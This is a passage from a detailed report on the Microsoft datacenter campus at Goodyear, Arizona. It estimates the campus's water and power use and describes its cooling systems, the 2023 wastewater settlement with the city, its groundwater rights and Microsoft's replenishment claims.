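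Load probably explains the remaining factor of three. Microsoft planned the campus for cloud servers, which tend to run well below their maximum, and whoever prepared the estimate may have assumed the buildings would fill slowly. GPUs on a long training run work close to full power for weeks. If all three evaporatively cooled buildings now hold busy GPUs, The Atlantic's figure of 56 million gallons, or less than 19 million per building, is probably too low. Chamber Business News' *Microsoft’s new sustainability initiative at datacenters* also suggests this, since it attributes to Microsoft the claim that the zero-evaporation design would save up to 160 million litres (42 million gallons) at a single Goodyear datacenter.

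The calculation at the 2022 rate, by contrast, gives too high a figure. At that rate, Buildings 1 and 2 at full load would have used about 300 million gallons in the year to June 2025, even allowing for Building 2's January opening. Microsoft's whole Phoenix area, which includes El Mirage and PHX 70, withdrew only 259 million gallons that year. At 1.2 litres per kilowatt-hour, the two buildings would have used at most about 160 million gallons, which fits within the total. PHX 10 would add to this figure if Epoch AI left it out of its count.

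### Which building uses which system

Sarah Chilton, Goodyear's deputy city attorney, told the council in March 2023 that only the first three buildings would be water-cooled, the Phoenix Business Journal reported. The agreement required air cooling for the fourth and fifth. This seems to conflict with reports that Building 3 holds GB200s, which need liquid cooling. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Microsoft's existing cluster did not support liquid cooling.

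The conflict goes away if Epoch AI's Building 1 is PHX 11, as the construction dates suggest. Building 3 would then be the fourth building by the city's count, which the agreement requires to be air-cooled. The table compares the two ways of matching the buildings, using the chips that SemiAnalysis reports.

| City's name | Cooling under the 2023 agreement | If Building 1 is PHX 11 | If Building 1 is PHX 10 |
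|---|---|---|---|
| PHX 10 | Evaporative allowed | Not in Epoch AI's count | Building 1, H100s |
| PHX 11 | Evaporative allowed | Building 1, H100s | Building 2, H200s |
| PHX 12 | Evaporative allowed | Building 2, H200s | Building 3, GB200s |
| PHX 13 | Air cooling required | Building 3, GB200s | Building 4, GB200s |
| PHX 14 | Air cooling required | Building 4, GB200s | Foundations in 2026 |

The power estimates also support the PHX 11 reading. Epoch AI gives Buildings 3 and 4 about 60 MW each, 50% more than Building 1 or 2, although the buildings have similar floor areas. This suggests that the design changed between Buildings 2 and 3, which is where the change would fall under the agreement.

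A statement from Microsoft suggests that Buildings 3 and 4 may instead use direct evaporative cooling. In October 2025, a month after Epoch AI's opening date for the two buildings, Microsoft said that its existing Arizona facilities used direct evaporative cooling and that future ones would use air-cooled chillers. But Epoch AI's date is approximate, so the company may have counted the two buildings as future facilities.

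If Building 3 is PHX 12, it could still hold GB200s. The agreement allowed evaporative cooling in the first three buildings but did not require it, so Microsoft could have installed chillers. Alternatively, it could have put heat exchangers beside the racks to pass heat from the liquid loops into the room's air, which the building would cool by evaporation.

### The zero-evaporation pilot

In December 2024 Microsoft announced that projects in Phoenix and in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, would pilot the zero-evaporation design in 2026. Chamber Business News places the Arizona pilot at Microsoft's "newest datacenter in Goodyear", which could be at the airport campus or at PHX 70. Microsoft has not named the building.

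None of the buildings at the airport campus fits the pilot's schedule well. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete in November 2025, before the pilot year, though Microsoft could have dated the pilot from their first full year of operation. Buildings 5 and 6 were still at the foundation stage in late April 2026, so they are unlikely to run in 2026. If Buildings 3 and 4 combine GB200s with air-cooled chillers, they may already evaporate no water for cooling, whether or not Microsoft considers either of them the pilot.

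The evidence that the design is running is better for other sites. In January 2026 Microsoft said it had deployed closed-loop cooling in several states "including Wisconsin and Georgia" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). For Arizona, the company has used the future tense. Hoodline's *Microsoft Shells Out $130 Million for Goodyear Dirt* (2026), published in June, quotes a Microsoft blog as saying that its newest AI datacenters in the West Valley "will use no water for cooling".

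### Water saved and electricity spent

Chillers could save a lot of water at this campus. If Buildings 3 and 4 used evaporative cooling, with water use at the recent Phoenix rate, their 121 MW of computers would need about 336 million gallons a year at full load, more than all of Microsoft's Phoenix datacenters combined withdrew in the year to June 2025.

In return, the buildings need more electricity. Microsoft acknowledges that mechanical cooling raises PUE, but expects only a "nominal" increase in annual energy use across its global fleet. Chip-level loops help because they work with warmer coolant, which outside air can often cool without the compressors. This is harder in Phoenix, where the air is hot for much of the year. The chillers need the most power on summer days, when residents are also running their air conditioners. Microsoft has not published a PUE for its air-cooled buildings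 in Goodyear.

Each increase of 0.1 in PUE would add 12 MW to the load of Buildings 3 and 4, or about 106 million kilowatt-hours a year. Some of the plants supplying this electricity also evaporate water. A steam plant typically gives off about two units of heat for each unit of electricity, and removing all that heat by evaporation takes around 3 litres of water per kilowatt-hour generated. At that rate, generating the extra electricity would evaporate about 320 million litres (84 million gallons) a year, a quarter of the water that the chillers save on site.

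The comparison is less favourable to chillers if it counts only evaporation, because half of the water delivered to an evaporatively cooled building would have gone to the sewer. The power plants would then evaporate half as much water as the chillers save, and a PUE increase of 0.2 would cancel the saving. Solar panels evaporate no water, and Microsoft's *Environmental Sustainability Report* lists reduced power-plant cooling as a benefit of its Arizona solar deal. Solar power helps on summer afternoons, but Phoenix often stays above 85°F well after sunset, when the chillers need power from other sources.

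## The dispute over water

Goodyear demanded air-cooled buildings because the city had no room for the salty wastewater that evaporative coolers discharge. Later public criticism concerned how much drinking water the campus uses in a desert and how little Microsoft and the city disclosed about that use.

### The failed plan to reuse cooling water

Under the 2019 agreement, Microsoft would treat the water left over from cooling and send it back to the city through a dedicated pipe. The city's surface water treatment plant would then turn it into drinking water. Only domestic sewage would go to the wastewater plant on 157th Avenue, through an existing sewer under Broadway Road.

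Until the dedicated pipe was ready, PHX 10 could also send its cooling water down the sewer, under conditions that City of Goodyear staff described in a report for the March 6, 2023 council meeting. Each litre could contain at most 1,400 milligrams of total dissolved solids (TDS), the salts and minerals in water.

That limit proved hard to meet. Microsoft has to circulate its cooling water at least twice to run efficiently, and this roughly doubles the TDS. City water with 700 milligrams per litre therefore leaves the building right at the limit, and anything saltier exceeds it. (The US guideline for drinking water, which concerns taste more than safety, is 500.)

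Microsoft could have met the limit by discharging the water sooner, but this would have used more water. If the city's water had 900 milligrams per litre, for example, the buildings could concentrate it only 1.56 times. For each gallon they evaporated, they would need 2.8 gallons and discharge 1.8 to the sewer, instead of needing two and discharging one.

Chilton, the deputy city attorney, told the council that removing the salt would be "cost prohibitive" and would take more water, the Phoenix Business Journal reported. Microsoft dropped the reuse plan and decided to send all its cooling discharge to the wastewater plant.

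The second building made the problem more pressing. In 2021 the city let Microsoft discharge up to 500,000 gallons a day from PHX 10 and PHX 11 into the Broadway Road sewer. A single building that took the 1 million gallons in the original design on a peak day and sent half to the sewer would use up that allowance. The city therefore barred anyone from occupying PHX 11 until Microsoft had built storage, a flow control system, and treatment works to limit the salt.

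By March 2023 PHX 11 was nearly finished, but these works were not. Staff attributed this to talks about a joint project. The city produces its own brine when it makes drinking water, and Microsoft had discussed joining the city's plan to deal with it. The talks produced no joint project because the city had not settled on a plan.

The wastewater plant could not accept more than the 500,000 gallons a day already promised to Microsoft. The city also needed the sewer back for neighbouring properties, which were now being developed. Its engineers had sized the pipe for those properties and had never meant it to carry Microsoft's industrial discharge.

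### The 2023 settlement

The council's third amendment let Microsoft open PHX 11 and continue building. In exchange, Microsoft agreed to air-cool every building after PHX 12, help pay for a larger wastewater plant, and build a dedicated discharge line to it by August 31, 2024. Chilton expected other users to need the old sewer around then.

| Term | Before the plant expansion | After the plant expansion |
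|---|---|---|
| Discharge to the plant | Up to 500,000 gallons a day; Microsoft stores the rest on site | 1.2 million gallons a day of capacity |
| Maximum TDS | 2,853 milligrams per litre | 1,400 milligrams per litre, or double the level in the city's water |
| Pipe for cooling discharge | Broadway Road sewer until August 2024 at the latest, then the dedicated line | Dedicated line |

The temporary salt limit is about twice the old one. At a flow of 500,000 gallons a day, Microsoft can send the plant up to 5.4 tonnes of dissolved solids daily, compared with 2.6 tonnes before. Ordinary wastewater treatment removes little salt, so the extra salt makes the treated water less useful for irrigation.

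Microsoft is to pay $36 million toward the wastewater plant's expansion. City staff assumed that 3 million gallons a day of new capacity would cost $90 million and that Microsoft would need 1.2 million gallons a day. The payment changes if those assumptions do, which gives the city some protection against rising costs. It replaces the wastewater impact fees the city would normally charge, and the city agreed to return the fees it had already collected. The city has to build the expansion and cover the other $54 million.

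Microsoft also deposited $5 million as security for the discharge line and any new water lines, but it must pay their full cost.

These terms suggest that air cooling also saved Microsoft money on sewage. Microsoft's sewage capacity of 1.2 million gallons a day is about 400,000 gallons for each of the three water-cooled buildings. Two more such buildings would have needed another 800,000 gallons a day, which would have cost $24 million at the same rate.

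Staff put the amendment on the consent agenda, the list of items a council usually passes together without debate. Chilton and Microsoft's attorney still spoke about it at the meeting, and the vote was unanimous. A week earlier, a resident had asked the council to include environmental impacts in its reports. The staff report on the amendment had a section on fiscal impact but none on the environment.

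Other places near Goodyear were also short of wastewater capacity. The Phoenix Business Journal reported that nearby Surprise had agreed to take 500,000 gallons of wastewater a day from a Red Bull plant because the plant's own utility was struggling to handle it.

### Whether the works were finished

According to the recitals in a later City of Goodyear resolution, a fourth amendment in June 2023 dealt with the public works the finished campus would need, based on an updated engineering study. The March agreement had required such a study, assuming that only the first three buildings would use water for cooling.

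The fifth amendment, from July 2024, lets Microsoft request temporary easements for "brine pipelines" across the booster station site and other city land. If these pipelines are part of the discharge line, Microsoft was still arranging the line's route less than two months before the deadline.

If Microsoft missed the deadline, the 2023 terms required it to store all its cooling discharge on site until the line was ready. At 500,000 gallons a day, the discharge would fill a tank the size of the booster station's in 36 hours. Since the campus kept growing in 2025, Microsoft probably either finished the line or got more time, but the public record does not show which. The City of Goodyear's February 2025 entry rated the whole agreement half complete and "at risk" but did not mention the line.

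The plant expansion will take longer. A City of Goodyear plan appears to schedule its construction for fiscal years 2025 to 2030, after a "re-rating", which usually means reassessing how much an existing plant can treat. The temporary limits could therefore last until 2030.

This matters for PHX 12, the last building that may use evaporative cooling. If the three water-cooled buildings each discharged 400,000 gallons on a hot day, Microsoft would have to store 700,000 of the 1.2 million gallons. It could avoid storing the water by running the buildings below their design peak or installing chillers in PHX 12.

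The Goodyear city council considered "amendments to infrastructure development agreements" on September 22, 2025, according to an automated summary of the meeting. The summary doesn't name a company, so the amendments could concern this campus, PHX 70 or another developer.

### Drinking water and secrecy

Journalists criticised Microsoft's water use in Arizona before the campus was widely known. Fortune's *AI ChatGPT usage fuels spike in Microsoft water consumption* (2023) described Iowa as a relatively efficient place to train AI and noted that Microsoft's Arizona datacenters consumed far more water for the same computing.

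The best-known criticism came from Karen Hao, who visited the Goodyear campus and wrote about it in The Atlantic in March 2024. She reported the estimate of 56 million gallons of drinking water a year and found that the city had redacted Microsoft's water use from its records as proprietary.

Despite the redactions, an upper bound on the campus's water demand was already public. A year earlier, the city had published the original design's daily maximum, the discharge limit and the plant capacity that Microsoft was paying for. Residents would need to know the campus's actual use to judge whether it was taking too much, and neither these figures nor Microsoft's later total for the whole Phoenix area shows that.

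The Atlantic's estimate of a year's water use by three datacenters is about twice what the city planned to buy for a baseball stadium for about four months. In March 2023, City of Goodyear staff set aside about $200,000 to buy just over 27 million gallons for Goodyear Ballpark, which was losing its free source of water. Reclaimed water made up 40% of that amount.

The ballpark figures also imply a price of about $7.50 per thousand gallons. At that price, 56 million gallons a year would cost $420,000, and the 333 million gallons that three 40 MW buildings might need at full load would cost $2.5 million. Microsoft may pay a different rate, but water is a small expense for a campus worth billions of dollars. The limits on sewage changed the design more than the price of water could have.

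### Where the water comes from

Microsoft brought its own water right. City of Goodyear staff identified it as a Type 1 grandfathered non-irrigation right, which in Arizona allows a landowner to pump groundwater because the land was once farmed. They expected it to provide enough water for the first three buildings. Microsoft is responsible for any additional supply.

The council's resolution also mentions agreements for "well sharing" and "water wheeling", which means carrying one party's water through another's pipes. The campus therefore probably gets drinking water from the city's mains, at least partly in exchange for groundwater that Microsoft has the right to pump.

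Type 1 rights generally allow at most three acre-feet a year for each acre of retired farmland. (An acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons.) If all 279 acres qualified, Microsoft could pump 837 acre-feet, or 273 million gallons, a year. The right may well cover less, because developers had laid out part of the site as a business park in the 1980s. Running all three buildings at full load with evaporative cooling would take 333 million gallons a year, more than even the maximum, so Microsoft might then need another source.

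Defenders of datacenters often argue that farms use roughly 70% of Arizona's water, and that a datacenter that replaces a farm may use no more than the farm did. Microsoft's groundwater right supports this argument because it comes from past farming, and the company's air-cooled buildings should use far less water than crops would. However, a farmer can leave a field unplanted in a dry year, while a datacenter needs the most water in the hottest weather. A right to pump groundwater also does not refill the aquifer.

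Goodyear relies on groundwater and on Colorado River water delivered by the Central Arizona Project canal. Both supplies are strained. The federal government declared the first shortage on the river for 2022, cutting Arizona's deliveries by 512,000 acre-feet, about 18% of the state's share. Farmers in Pinal County, south-east of Phoenix, absorbed much of the cut, while cities largely kept their supplies. Microsoft's Phoenix-area datacenters withdrew about 800 acre-feet in the year to June 2025, equal to less than 0.2% of the cut in Arizona's deliveries. The datacenters did not cause the shortage, but their demand still matters to the small cities that supply them.

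The rules for sharing such cuts expire at the end of 2026. In May of that year, Silvana Burgos, Goodyear's water planning adviser, briefed local developers on the river, including a proposal from the Lower Basin states (Arizona, California and Nevada). According to the City of Goodyear's meeting notes (2026), the message was that Arizona "is not running out of water; it is running out of cheap water". If so, the most likely effect on residents is higher bills. The council had already begun updating its utility rates in September 2025.

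Arizona requires developers of new subdivisions in the Phoenix area to show that they have enough water for 100 years. In 2023 the state projected that groundwater there would fall about 4% short of demand over the next century, and it stopped approving new subdivisions that depended on groundwater alone. The 100-year rule does not apply to datacenters in the same way, which helps explain why critics see them as competing with housing.

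City officials were more optimistic. Greg Brown, chairman of Goodyear's Citizens Water Advisory Committee, said in InFocus (2024) that the city had a 100-year supply for "current needs and near future growth" and that the committee was looking for new sources. The city has since made plans to apply to renew the state designation that recognises its 100-year supply. Renewal will depend partly on how much growth the city expects.

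### Whether replenishment helps Goodyear

Microsoft aims to be "water positive" by 2030, which means restoring more water than it consumes. The water it claims to have restored in the Phoenix area is 2.7 times what its datacenters there withdrew in the year to June 2025.

How much Goodyear benefits from the water offset projects depends on where they are. Wemhoff, a specialist at Villanova University, argues in SourceMaterial's *Big Tech’s data centre push will take water from the world’s driest areas* that water offsets cannot work like carbon offsets. Removing a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate anywhere, but adding water in one place does not help a distant community that has lost some.

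The Phoenix area has several separate water supplies, so the same objection can apply within it. Water saved on the Salt or Verde River mainly helps the cities and farms with rights to those rivers. Leaving more water in the Colorado could make future cuts less severe, but Goodyear would share that benefit with every other user. To offset the campus's groundwater use directly, a project would have to add water to the aquifer that supplies Goodyear or reduce pumping from it. Microsoft's regional total does not show how much of the restored water comes from projects that do either.

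The water storage facility that Microsoft is helping to pay for in Goodyear may be the replacement for the booster station. A larger tank would make the city's system more reliable but would not add a new source of water. Microsoft's payment for the wastewater plant likewise buys treatment capacity rather than a new supply, though the city can reuse some of the treated water.

Of Microsoft's measures, air cooling has the clearest benefit for Goodyear because it avoids the demand for water. It does not reduce water use in the older buildings, and Microsoft has not announced a plan to convert them.

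In 2026 Goodyear drafted its first new zoning ordinance since 1999. At the May meeting, a planning manager thanked the public for its feedback, "especially" on battery storage and datacenters. The city planned to vote on the ordinance on July 7. Zoning can restrict where companies build new datacenters, but the water terms for the airport campus are in Microsoft's agreement with the city.
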